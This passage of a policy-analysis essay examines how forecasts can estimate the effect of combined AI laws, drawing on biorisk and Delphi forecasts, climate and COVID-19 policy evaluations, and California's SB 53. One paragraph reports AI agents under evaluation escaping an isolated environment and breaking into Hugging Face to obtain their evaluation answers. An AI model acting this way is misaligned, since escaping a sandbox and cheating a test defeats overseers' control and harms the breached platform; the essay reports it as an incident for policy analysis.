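In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues later asked a similar question of a different panel, made up of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. They defined the outbreak slightly more broadly, to include one that caused $1 trillion in damage. Although AI had by then passed the virology test, the panel's median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%. If the earlier experts' conditional forecast had described how informed people would react,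 the figure should have been closer to 1.5%. The panels differed, so this isn't a clean test, but it suggests that forecasters may react more strongly to a condition they are told to imagine than to the same condition once it is true. Forecasters told to imagine a strict new law might overreact in the same way.

Parry and colleagues mainly studied forecasts of a randomized trial. Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, some with only the internet and others with AI models too. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group to complete the three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Superforecasters were the most accurate and virologists the least, even though virologists knew the laboratory work best.

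Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again after seeing the results, and their median estimate of outbreak risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. So forecasters had underestimated how soon AI would get high test scores, and had expected it to help novices in a laboratory too early. The second mistake matters more for a policy forecast because safeguards can't remove a risk that AI has not added. The 0.85-point reduction depends on AI having enabled half of non-experts to produce influenza.

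### From biosecurity to AI legislation

In the biorisk study, experts expected a well-chosen pair of measures to remove most of one AI-related risk. That result applies only partly to slowdown, authorization and liability policies.

Authorization is the closest of the three to the study's model safeguards, because a public authority could refuse to approve a model that was easy to jailbreak or whose weights the developer planned to publish. But the forecasters assumed that the safeguards were in place, and an approval rule might not produce them. Even if a national authority secured every model at home, authorization would remove much less risk than the study's safeguards if a foreign developer published an equally capable model, because an attacker needs only one capable model without safeguards.

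The policy questions take the dangerous capability as given, so they leave out a slowdown, which works by delaying it. The other figures give a rough idea of how the policies would combine. If a slowdown kept AI from helping non-experts make influenza until after 2028, the risk that year might stay near 0.3%, which is 0.95 percentage points below the 1.25% forecast. If the two safeguards had already lowered the risk to 0.4%, the same slowdown would probably remove only 0.1 or 0.2 points more. The risk would fall to about 0.1% if the slowdown and the safeguards combined independently, but part of the original 0.3% comes from accidents and from attackers who need no help from AI. For this harm, a slowdown and good safeguards would therefore overlap heavily within a single year, though the slowdown might still be worth having if the safeguards took several years to put in place.

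The study includes no equivalent of liability. IFP mentions that without good records, investigators would struggle to trace misused DNA to the company that made it. A screening law that also required records would make it easier to hold a careless supplier responsible, so liability might reduce risk more in a package with such a law than alone.

The study's two measures also work through different industries. If an AI company fails to secure its model, a DNA supplier can still catch the order. Slowdown, authorization and liability all act on AI developers, and the first two may rely on the same tests and the same regulator, so they are more likely to fail together. Once a model has escaped its developer's control, there is no physical supply comparable to DNA that could be screened to prevent harm. The harms also differ in size, since a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity would kill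 about 8,000 times as many people as an epidemic that kills 100,000.

### The Delphi study of 24 risks

In late 2025, a much larger panel of 272 experts forecast the effect of a general package across many kinds of harm, in a three-round Delphi study reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). For each of 24 risks, the experts spread their probability over five levels of harm that AI might cause by late 2030. The top level, catastrophic, meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to things such as democratic norms.

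The experts forecast each risk under two scenarios. Under business as usual, organizations and governments continue what they already do but add no further measures aimed at AI. This is closer to a no-policy scenario than an ordinary baseline is. In the other scenario, a set of measures called "pragmatic mitigations" is in place, and the experts gave one forecast per risk for the whole set.

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With the mitigations, five stayed above 10%:

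- dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design
- weapons and cyberattacks
- environmental harm
- inequality and unemployment
- centralization of power

All 24 risks stayed above 5%. The fall from 18 to five in the number of risks above 10% could partly reflect small changes, because a risk that went from 10.1% to 9.9% would count as much toward it as one that halved. Saeri and colleagues describe 10% as a reference level and warn that small changes to the definitions of harm could move some risks across it.

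The published figures put limits on the size of the reduction for two of the risks. The experts gave competitive dynamics, the danger that racing developers or states release unsafe systems, a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual. With the mitigations, this fell to between 5% and 10%, a relative reduction of about 40% to 70%. The estimate for dangerous capabilities was 21.5% under business as usual and stayed above 10% with the mitigations, a relative reduction of less than 54%. These limits are loose, but they suggest that the experts expected a realistic package to be clearly useful but to leave much of the risk in place.

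The 24 risks can't be combined into a single total because the categories overlap. Saeri and colleagues point out that an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon could fall under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 71%.

#### Why the package forecast cannot show interaction

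A forecast for a whole package does not show how the effects of its policies combine. Suppose a package of a slowdown and authorization is forecast to halve a risk from 16% to 8%. Each row of this invented example fits that forecast equally well.

| Slowdown alone | Authorization alone | Independence benchmark | Interaction in the 8% package |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 12% | 6% | Negative: authorization adds nothing |
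| 10% | 12.8% | 8% | None |
| 14% | 15% | 13.1% | Positive: each needs the other |

In the top row, a legislature could drop authorization without losing any protection. In the bottom row, dropping it would raise the risk from 8% to 14%. The benchmark depends on two numbers that the package forecast doesn't contain, and surveying more experts or adding rounds would not supply them. The experts whose median forecast is 8% might also disagree about which of the three rows is right.

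An analyst also cannot fill the gap with single-policy forecasts from another study, because panels' starting estimates of risk differ enough to obscure any interaction between policies. In Wave 9 of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about any AI-driven event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave no more than a 25% chance of such an event by 2031. The Delphi panel gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone, with a much higher threshold of 1 million deaths. The Delphi study averaged its experts' probabilities, which gives more weight to high answers than a median does, and it also counted intangible harms.

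### Slow and rapid progress

The institute's panel has not forecast a slowdown, but Wave 9, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, did compare worlds in which AI develops at different speeds. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert gave these probabilities of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years:

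| Catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 92% lower |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% | 80% lower |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% | 80% lower |

Both optimists and pessimists on the panel argued that faster progress raises risk by leaving policy and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to meet the definition, and some expected smaller accidents to lead to protective rules first. The shared argument supports a slowdown and the idea that a slowdown helps other policies work.

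The forecasts suggest that a slowdown could cut the risk by 2050 from 5% to 1%, a relative reduction of 80%, if it turned a rapid-progress world into a slow-progress one. Few proposals would come close to that. Suppose a forecaster considers only these two scenarios and gives rapid progress a 40% chance. Her estimate of the risk is then 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 1% = 2.6%. A speed limit that cut the chance of rapid progress to 30% would lower that to 2.2%, a relative reduction of 15%. Each cut of 10 percentage points in the chance of rapid progress lowers her estimate by 0.4 points, provided that the policy changes nothing else.

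That proviso is demanding because the scenarios specify AI's abilities only up to 2030, and most of the difference in risk appears later. The gap between the two forecasts is 0.92 points by 2030 and 4 points by 2050, so more than three quarters of it builds up after the period the scenarios describe. Progress that is slow because research is hard may stay slow in the 2030s, but progress slowed by a law can speed up as soon as the law lapses. A slowdown that ended in 2030 might therefore reduce risk by the early part of the gap but little of the rest.

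The slow-progress scenario also assumes that progress is slow worldwide, while a law would bind only developers within its jurisdiction. Each scenario includes whatever other policies the experts expected to go with it. They gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI release on safety grounds by 2030, and such restrictions seem more likely if AI advances rapidly. The 5% forecast may therefore already include some benefit from release rules. If so, adding authorization to the rapid scenario would count some of that benefit twice.

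In AIRO, assuming faster progress raised the AI models' risk forecast for 2030 by a factor of 1.42, compared with a factor of 12.5 between the panel's scenarios. The figures are compatible because AIRO compared moderately fast progress with the models' overall forecast, while Wave 9 compared two very different scenarios. Dividing a fivefold or twelvefold difference by the years of delay to estimate the effect of each year of slowdown would assume that risk rises evenly between the scenarios, which neither study tested.

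How much slow progress reduces harm also depends heavily on the type of harm. The same experts expected losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI in 2031 to reach $70 billion under rapid progress and $46 billion under slow progress. That 34% reduction is less than half the relative reduction for catastrophes by 2050. Criminals can do a lot of damage with an AI that is only a capable assistant, so a package meant to reduce cybercrime would have to rely more on its other measures.

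To measure an interaction, the institute could add a single policy to this design. It could ask the same people to forecast risk under slow and rapid progress, each with and without a specified approval rule. If the experts expected the rule to remove 30% of the risk under slow progress but only 10% under rapid progress, they would be forecasting that the rule works better when there is more time. The forecasts would not cover a law that slows progress, but they would directly test the most common argument for combining such a law with an approval rule.

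### Earlier exercises, one condition at a time

In 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held a two-day workshop to look for the best policies against misaligned AI. About 20 participants considered possible actions by the US government and leading AI companies, one policy at a time. Only five or six people answered a typical question, so one person changing their mind could move the median. Metaculus described the forecasts as having "low to moderate resilience", meaning that further information could easily change them.

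Many questions were about a step toward catastrophe rather than catastrophe itself. For policies on computer hardware, participants forecast whether more than ten developers would be at the forefront of AI in 2030, and the two medians were 51% and 68%. Converting that 17-point difference into a change in catastrophic risk would also require forecasting how much more dangerous it is to have many leading developers than a few.

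One group at the workshop wrote a story about a lasting pause, in which export controls held back China's AI development, a treaty banned the largest training runs, and governments required chips that they could track and shut down remotely. China joined the treaty because its access to chips depended on joining. The story describes a strong positive interaction, since the treaty would have failed without the hardware controls, but it gives no probabilities for the treaty with and without them.

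A year later, the Forecasting Research Institute published a method that could handle such combinations. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their estimates of the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their extinction forecast would change depending on whether it happened.

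The interviews used joint conditions. In a conditional tree, each event can depend on the events before it, and interviewees usually followed one path through three dates, with increasingly strong signs of danger. An appendix also covers a survey of question combinations. But the report's main results rate the 75 questions separately, and the questions it highlights are warning signs, such as an AI that developers have to disable after it seeks power. McCaslin and colleagues leave forecasts of which policies would most reduce risk to a later stage of the research. The report's tests of joint conditions therefore don't compare a policy package with its parts.

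The study's ranking could also mislead someone looking for effective policies. It scores each question by its value of information, which combines how far an event would change a forecast with how likely the event is. A question about restrictions on computing power scored 0.13% of the maximum, while one about AI causing large-scale deaths and meeting an ineffectual response scored 6.34%. The low score doesn't mean that restrictions would achieve little. Suppose a forecaster currently puts a risk at 1%. She would lower her forecast to 0.5% if a strict law passed, but she gives it only a 2% chance of passing. Learning whether it passes would change her forecast by about 0.02 points on average. If a weaker law had an even chance of passing and would lower her forecast to 0.8%, learning whether it passes would change her forecast by 0.2 points, ten times as much.

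Forecasters could use a conditional tree to fully test a package of the three policies. The tree would have one level of branches for each policy, adopted or not, and would end in eight scenarios, one for each combination. The superforecasters in the 2024 study spent at most a minute on each of their quickest forecasts, so eight more would take little time.

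## What policy packages have done in other fields

No researcher has measured how a package of AI policies affects catastrophic risk, but there is better evidence on packages from climate policy and the COVID-19 pandemic. Governments introduced policies both singly and together, and statisticians could measure the carbon dioxide emissions and infections that followed. These data show how large an effect some packages had, and how hard it is to tell which policy produced it.

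### Climate policy

*Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions* (Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues, 2024) examines about 1,500 policies, from carbon taxes to building codes, that 41 countries adopted or tightened between 1998 and 2022. These countries produced 81% of the world's emissions in 2019.

Stechemesser and colleagues started from emissions data, whereas most evaluations start from a known policy and measure what followed. For each sector of each country's economy, they estimated expected emissions from the country's population, economic output, weather and long-term trend, using other countries as a comparison group. They then used a machine-learning method to find "breaks", points where emissions fell abruptly below the expected level, and checked which policies the country had adopted or tightened within two years of each break.

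The study found 69 breaks, with an average fall of 19.4%. Of these, 63 coincided with at least one policy, and about 70% with two or more.

| Sector | Breaks found | Average fall in emissions | Share of matched breaks with a policy mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 24 | 22.7% | 60% |
| Transport | 19 | 12.6% | 94% |
| Industry | 16 | 18.4% | 54% |
| Electricity | 10 | 26.0% | 67% |

One of the matches is in British electricity, where emissions fell abruptly in 2015 and again in 2016. Earlier research had attributed most of the drop to a minimum carbon price introduced for power companies in 2013. The policy database shows that Britain had also tightened its air pollution standards, announced the end of coal power and supported renewable energy in several ways. The method cannot show how much each policy contributed. Green and Staffell had to simulate the whole power system to estimate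 that.

#### Starting from successes

The study's main weakness is that a search for large falls in emissions cannot show how often packages fail. If 70% of the 63 matched breaks followed a package, about 44 packages and 19 single policies succeeded. If governments had tried 440 packages and 95 single policies, packages would have succeeded 10% of the time and single policies 20%. If they had instead tried 220 packages and 190 single policies, packages would have succeeded 20% of the time and single policies 10%, but the 70% figure would be the same.

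Some of the matches may also be coincidences, because governments adopt climate policies so often. If the 1,500 policies were spread evenly over 41 countries, four sectors and 25 years, any five-year window in one sector of one country would contain about 1.8 of them. With random timing, 84% of such windows would contain at least one policy and 55% would contain two or more. The actual figures of 91% and 70% are higher, but not by much. This is only a rough check, because real policies bunch together in some countries and years, but it suggests that finding a policy near a break is weak evidence that the policy caused the break, unless other research supports the link.

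Michael Grubb of University College London raised a different objection in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to analysis of 1,500 climate policies*. Grubb called the study the most sophisticated to date, but said it misses thousands of smaller efforts, which often reinforce one another, because it looks only at large breaks. The smallest fall in emissions the method could detect was between 4.5% and 13%, so it might miss a package that lowered emissions by 2% a year for a decade.

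Some of the supporting research is also disputed. Stechemesser and colleagues cite a review for the effects of carbon prices in Britain and China. That review found emission reductions under at least 17 of 21 pricing schemes. In *The power of carbon pricing*, Piseddu, Brodeur and colleagues (2026) applied stricter criteria to the review and were left with nine effective schemes, eight of them in China. They argue that most carbon prices are too low for their effects to stand out from ordinary variation in emissions.

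#### In a package and alone

Stechemesser and colleagues also found that emissions from buildings fell by an average of about 32% when bans and phase-outs were part of a package, and 13% when they were used alone. Policies could produce this gap without reinforcing each other. If a ban removes 13% of emissions and the other measures independently remove 22% of the rest, the total reduction is 32%. The two averages also come from different countries, and a government that adopts several policies at once may be more determined to cut emissions.

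Taxes on carbon and fuel were the exception, because in every sector they did about as well alone as in a package, or better. Product labels and cuts to fossil fuel subsidies appeared near large breaks only as part of packages, which could mean that they need other policies to work or that governments rarely try them alone.

The OECD (2025), which supplied the policy data, wrote in a summary of the study that policy mixes reduce emissions more effectively than stand-alone policies. Stechemesser and colleagues are more cautious in the study itself, saying they cannot rule out that one policy in a mix produces most of the reduction, or that another policy weakens it.

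### The COVID-19 pandemic

In early 2020, governments closed schools and businesses, limited gatherings and ordered people to stay at home, often within days of each other. *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19* (Brauner, Mindermann and colleagues, 2020) estimated the effect of each measure in 34 European and seven other countries between January 22 and May 30.

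The study used reported cases and deaths to estimate daily infections, and from those the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. It then related each country's daily reproduction number to the measures in force that day. It used a Bayesian hierarchical model, which estimates an average effect for each measure but lets the effect vary between countries.

If *R*₀ is the reproduction number without any measures, and *e*₁, *e*₂ and so on are the shares that the measures remove, the model calculates the reproduction number as

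*R* = *R*₀ × (1 − *e*₁) × (1 − *e*₂) × …

This is the independence benchmark, applied to transmission instead of catastrophic risk. Brauner and colleagues consider it plausible because a measure should have a smaller absolute effect when transmission is already low. The next table applies their average estimates one after another, starting from their average *R*₀ of 3.3.

| Measure added | Share removed | Reproduction number | Fall |
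|---|---|---|---|
| Gatherings limited to 10 people | 42% | 1.91 | 1.39 |
| Schools and universities closed | 38% | 1.19 | 0.73 |
| Most nonessential businesses closed | 27% | 0.87 | 0.32 |
| Stay-at-home order | 13% | 0.75 | 0.11 |

All the measures together reduced transmission by 77% (95% interval 67% to 85%). This total is fairly well supported, since many countries had most of the measures in force at once and transmission fell steeply there. But the model has no interaction term, so it could not show whether combining two measures made either more or less effective.

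The diminishing returns in the last column also depend on what the researcher counts. If the stay-at-home order lowered the reproduction number by 13% for ten rounds of infection, each lasting about five days, daily infections at the end would be about 75% lower than without the order.

#### Measures adopted at the same time

Most of the countries closed schools and universities on or near the same day. Only Iceland and Sweden closed universities while leaving schools open. Brauner and colleagues therefore report a single figure of 38% for the two closures combined. The data would look almost the same if one closure had removed 38% and the other nothing, or if each had removed about 21%. Data from more countries that closed both at once would not separate the two effects.

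Other measures were easier to separate because governments introduced them in different orders. The average pair of measures had a total of 504 days, across all the countries, on which only one was in force. The lowest figure for any pair was 148 days.

Stay-at-home orders were almost always added when other measures were already in place, so the 13% is the additional effect of an order introduced last. Two earlier studies, by Flaxman and colleagues and by Hsiang and colleagues, found a much larger effect because they attributed some of the other measures' effect to the order. The studies partly measured different things, and a politician who compared the results without noticing this might conclude that researchers disagreed about lockdowns.

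#### Criticism and later studies

Brauner and colleagues built on Flaxman's model. Soltesz and colleagues had shown that Flaxman's estimates for single measures were highly sensitive to modeling choices. In response, Brauner and colleagues re-estimated their own results under 206 alternative conditions. Closing schools and universities reduced transmission by more than 35% in 96% of these tests, and limiting gatherings to 10 people did so in 99%. Estimates for the 1,000-person limit varied the most. However, only three of the tests changed the model's structure, while 125 changed assumptions about the delays between infection, confirmation and death.

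A policy's average effect can hide considerable differences between countries. *Estimating and explaining cross-country variation in the effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions* (Banholzer, Feuerriegel and Vach, 2022) found that restrictions worked considerably better in countries such as Switzerland and New Zealand than in countries such as France and Singapore.

*Evaluating the direct effect of vaccination and non-pharmaceutical interventions* (2024), which covered 38 European countries over almost three years, estimated the interaction between vaccination and restrictions instead of assuming there was none. Restrictions became less effective as vaccination rose. Overlap would produce this pattern, since a restriction prevents fewer infections if vaccines have already protected the people who would have met. The finding doesn't contradict the earlier model, which covered only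 the months before vaccines, but it shows that the effects of policies can be independent in one package but not in another.

### Which lessons apply to AI

The effects of individual measures would probably be harder to separate in an AI package than in a lockdown. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start on the same day and apply to the same few companies, so researchers would have the same difficulty with the whole package that they had with school and university closures. State laws add little variation. New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's, and *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that all three states define a reportable incident identically. Congress could make the effects easier to separate by starting the measures at different times, but that would leave some risks uncovered for longer.

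Diminishing returns probably carry over to AI governance too, at least where measures overlap. The fourth pandemic restriction, a stay-at-home order, lowered the reproduction number by less than a tenth as much as the first. Part of that difference arises because it came last, but it also had the smallest relative effect of the four.

AI rules, like climate rules, can also be evaded. Stechemesser and colleagues suggest that some climate rules do little alone because they cover only new cars or appliances, or because people use efficient machines more. A price on fuel covers old machines and discourages the extra use. A rule on AI releases has a similar gap, since developers can keep models for internal use. Unlike viruses, companies can plan around a rule, so climate policy is probably a better guide here than epidemic policy.

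In the biorisk study, the median expert expected two safeguards to remove 68% of the risk. That is close to the 77% for pandemic restrictions, which applied to most of a country's population, and far above the 19.4% average for climate policies, even though that average includes only large successes. Neither the pandemic figure nor the climate figure is a base rate for AI, where a few developers may be easier to supervise than millions of drivers. But a forecaster who expects an AI package to remove two thirds of a risk should be able to explain why it would work more like a lockdown than like a typical successful climate package.

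AI policy lacks the data that made both studies possible. New infections showed up as confirmed cases after about 11 days on average, and as deaths after about 22, so researchers could see within weeks whether a measure was working. They also had dozens of countries to compare. An AI catastrophe would be rare, and a single dangerous model could harm countries that had adopted the package as badly as those that hadn't. In that case, even a hundred countries with different laws would not provide a clean comparison group.

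### The first year of California's SB 53

Researchers can at least observe whether companies comply with an AI law. California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, is a small package centered on transparency. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers. According to the law firm O'Melveny, developers must also regularly send the office their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and penalties can reach $1 million per violation. An analysis for the California Assembly says the law does not prescribe particular safety standards. It therefore does not require developers to slow down or get authorization before releasing a model.

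*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check those disclosures. By that standard, the results of the first eleven months were mixed.

#### Published frameworks

Anthropic was the first major developer to publish a plan for complying with California's AI safety law, on December 19, 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that the frameworks sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or clear rules about who decides.

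Even the publication of these frameworks is hard to attribute to California's law. Twelve developers had already issued frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, and the European Union was introducing similar duties at about the same time. An analyst trying to tell which law prompted a company's update would have the same difficulty that Brauner and colleagues had in separating the effects of closing schools from those of closing universities.

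Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced how companies changed their frameworks between versions. Of the material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. Zhu also found that a reader could not identify 64% of material changes from the company's own account of the revision. For about half of these, the account mentioned the general subject but not what had changed. Changes that weakened commitments were harder to identify than changes that strengthened them.

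SB 53 requires a company to publish a justification within 30 days when it materially modifies its framework. Readers could not identify 60% of the changes in revisions made before the law took effect and 67% in those made afterward. Zhu draws no causal conclusion, because the comparison rests on three revisions before the law and five after. Language models also did much of the coding, and no second person checked it independently. The duty to justify changes does not appear to have made them easier to follow. A justification can explain why a company revised its framework without listing what it changed.

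#### Compliance and incidents

It is harder to tell whether companies follow their frameworks. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) warned that the state had no systematic way to verify compliance and would have to rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The first public dispute followed that pattern. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law, Mission Local reported.

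A more serious test came in the summer, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped from an isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to their evaluation. A state official said the hack did not meet the threshold for a report under SB 53. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of the law's four categories of incident require actual harm, such as an injury or death. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, and only if the incident shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. They think it is far from clear that the hack met all of those conditions.

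The public learned of the hack because Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The attorney general has opened an investigation.

California nearly adopted a stronger package in 2024, SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Its sponsor, Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the Hugging Face incident. He may be right that the bill would have required the incident to be reported, but nobody can observe whether audits would have prevented the escape.

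The incident also shows why a count of reports would be a poor measure of risk, since a year with no reports under SB 53 could still include the Hugging Face hack. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), Newsom asked state agencies in September for recommendations on wider incident reporting, mandatory independent verification and shutdown powers. If California widens the definition of a reportable incident, reports will probably rise even if developers become more careful. To compare the years fairly, a researcher would have to apply the new definition to old incidents, including any that companies never disclosed.

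## Whether a conditional forecast measures a policy's effect

Governor Newsom vetoed a strict AI bill in 2024, then asked state agencies for stronger measures in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Governments often tighten rules after something goes wrong, so strict laws tend to appear when risk is high. A forecaster asked for the risk under a strict AI law will therefore estimate it for the kind of world that passes such a law. A legislator instead needs to know the risk if Congress passed the law in the world as it is.

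Statisticians write the risk in worlds that adopt a law as P(catastrophe | law), and the risk if someone imposed the law from outside as P(catastrophe | do(law)). Balke and Pearl (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Policy Analysis in Structural Models*, illustrate the difference with taxes. Governments set taxes in response to economic conditions, so past data on tax rates reflect those conditions as well as the effects of the taxes. To isolate a policy's effect, Balke and Pearl take a causal model, replace the equation that normally determines the policy with a chosen value, and keep the other equations unchanged. For an AI law, the replaced equation would be the one describing how an accident makes Congress more likely to act.

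FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* shows how far a conditional forecast can be from a policy's effect. FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, used Claude Opus 5 to forecast the chance of an AI-caused event with more than $1 billion in damage. The forecast was 62% if US legislators paused frontier training before the end of 2026, and 8% if they did not. According to the model's explanation, a pause had only a 1.5% chance, and Congress would pass one within weeks only after a severe shock, which would also make large damages likely. The gap therefore doesn't mean that a pause would make such a disaster almost eight times as likely. FutureSearch considers the forecast well reasoned and attributes the problem to the question.

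### A slowdown that seems to raise risk

In an invented example, a slowdown removes a third of the risk in every world, but governments adopt it mostly after a serious AI incident.

| | Worlds with an incident | Worlds without one |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all worlds | 20% | 80% |
| Risk without a slowdown | 18% | 3% |
| Risk with a slowdown | 12% | 2% |
| Chance that governments adopt it | 60% | 5% |

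If no world had a slowdown, the average risk would be 0.2 × 18% + 0.8 × 3% = 6%. If every world had one, the average risk would be 4%. The causal effect of a slowdown is therefore a reduction of 2 percentage points.

Governments adopt the slowdown in 16% of all worlds, made up of 12% that have had an incident and 4% that have not. Three quarters of the adopting worlds have therefore had an incident. The risk is 12% in those worlds and 2% in the other adopting worlds, so the average is 0.75 × 12% + 0.25 × 2% = 9.5%, compared with 4.4% in worlds that don't adopt the slowdown. An accurate conditional forecast would make the slowdown appear to more than double the risk.

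Some participants in Wave 9 of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expected warning events to trigger protective rules. Those who expected a government to soon restrict an AI release cited Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model, which they took as evidence that AI had already become dangerously capable. For a forecaster with that view, the condition "if a government restricts a release" is partly evidence of how dangerous AI has become.

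### How packages select different worlds

The less likely a policy is, the more its adoption can reveal about the world. If governments adopt a policy with probability *p*, any background condition can be at most 1/*p* times as common in worlds where they adopt it as in worlds generally. The limit is about six times for a policy with a 16% probability, and about 67 times at the 1.5% that Opus 5 gave a pause. A package that includes a slowdown can't be more likely than a slowdown with or without other policies, so it leaves at least as much room for selection. But a slowdown without the other policies may be less likely than the package, especially if legislators usually pass measures in bundles.

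Suppose that authorization would remove a quarter of the risk that the slowdown leaves in the example. The package then leaves a 9% risk in worlds with an incident and 1.5% in the others, and imposing it everywhere would lower the average risk from the slowdown's 4% to 3%. Governments might pass a slowdown in fairly calm times but agree to the whole package only in a panic. If an incident has occurred in half the worlds with the slowdown alone and in nine tenths of those with the package, the conditional forecasts are 7% for the slowdown and 8.25% for the package, so the package appears worse even though it reduces risk more.

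Selection can also make a package look more effective than it is. In another invented case, the leading governments cooperate in a quarter of worlds. The risk without any policy is 3% in those worlds and 7% in the rest, so the average is again 6%. A slowdown cuts the risk by a quarter in every world, and adding authorization doesn't reduce it further. Governments are equally likely to adopt the slowdown alone whether or not they cooperate. The package requires agreement on tests and enforcement, so governments cooperate in four fifths of the worlds where they adopt it.

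| | Slowdown alone | Package |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm: risk if imposed everywhere | 4% | 3% |
| Alarm: conditional forecast | 7% | 8.25% |
| Cooperation: risk if imposed everywhere | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Cooperation: conditional forecast | 4.5% | 2.85% |

In the cooperation example, the two policies would appear to have strong synergy, because authorization seems to remove 1.65 points when combined with a slowdown but would remove nothing if imposed alone. All of that difference arises because the governments were already cooperating. If negotiating the package had made them cooperate, the improvement would count as part of the package's effect. So the forecaster has to separate cooperation that existed before the agreement from cooperation that the agreement created.

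Alarm and cooperation could both influence the same forecast. A treaty might need a frightening incident to start negotiations and competent governments to finish them. The stronger influence would then determine the direction of the error, and surveying more forecasters would not reduce the error.

### Asking for the effect directly

The simplest remedy is to tell the forecaster to estimate what the policy would cause. FutureSearch prompts its AI forecaster to imagine sitting in the room with the decision maker and to treat each option as a separate hypothetical. The forecaster must include everything that follows from the decision, including other people's reactions. This matters for AI laws because a forecaster who held foreign developers' behavior fixed would miss any move abroad.

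FutureSearch says the method works when a specific person is deciding, that person supplies the relevant context, and the decision is soon and hard to reverse. Grants meet these conditions well. An AI law meets them poorly because hundreds of legislators decide, negotiations can take years, and a later Congress can repeal it. FutureSearch says the method did not fix its own example of the training pause. FutureSearch, which has a product to sell, also bases its claim that the method works about as well as a good human adviser on reading the AI's reasoning.

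The researchers whom Alexander interviewed at the Forecasting Research Institute were unenthusiastic about simply telling an AI model to answer the causal question. They suggested building a causal forecast from many conditional ones, each with the background stated. In the incident example, this means asking for the risk under a slowdown in worlds with an incident and in worlds without one, then weighting the answers by how common those worlds are overall:

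P(catastrophe | do(slowdown)) = 0.2 × 12% + 0.8 × 2% = 4%

The weights are what remove the selection. Using 75% and 25%, the shares among adopting worlds, would bring back the misleading 9.5%.

Ten background variables with two values each produce 1,024 combinations, and testing all eight combinations of three policies under each one would take 8,192 forecasts. Alexander says this would be crazy to ask of people but could be easy for an AI forecaster. At least one company tries something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works.

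The variables that a forecaster holds fixed have to describe the world before the policy takes effect. If a forecaster holds AI capabilities in 2030 fixed while comparing worlds with and without a slowdown, the slowdown will seem almost useless, because it works by limiting capabilities. AIRO could easily run into this problem. The Forecasting Research Institute presents its conditional forecasts as a way to study both capabilities and policies, but a question that fixed the capability score and then added a slowdown would exclude most of the effect it was meant to measure.

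Stating the background also leaves out any factor the researcher did not think of. For example, among worlds with an incident, those that adopt the package may have had the worst incidents. Splitting "incident" into minor and severe would help, but if the researcher kept adding such distinctions, some combinations would be so unusual that a forecaster would have little basis for an answer. One example may be a Congress that passes all three policies in a calm year with no public pressure.

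### Letting chance decide

Designers of prediction markets ran into this problem years ago. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed futarchy, in which governments would adopt the policies that traders in betting markets expect to work best. They would bet on an outcome under each policy and get their money back if the government chose a different one. In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, dynomight objects that such markets share the problems of observational studies. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* gives an example in which the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States is one in three if Hillary Clinton is president and one in four if Jeb Bush is. A market would favor Bush even though the choice between them does not affect the risk.

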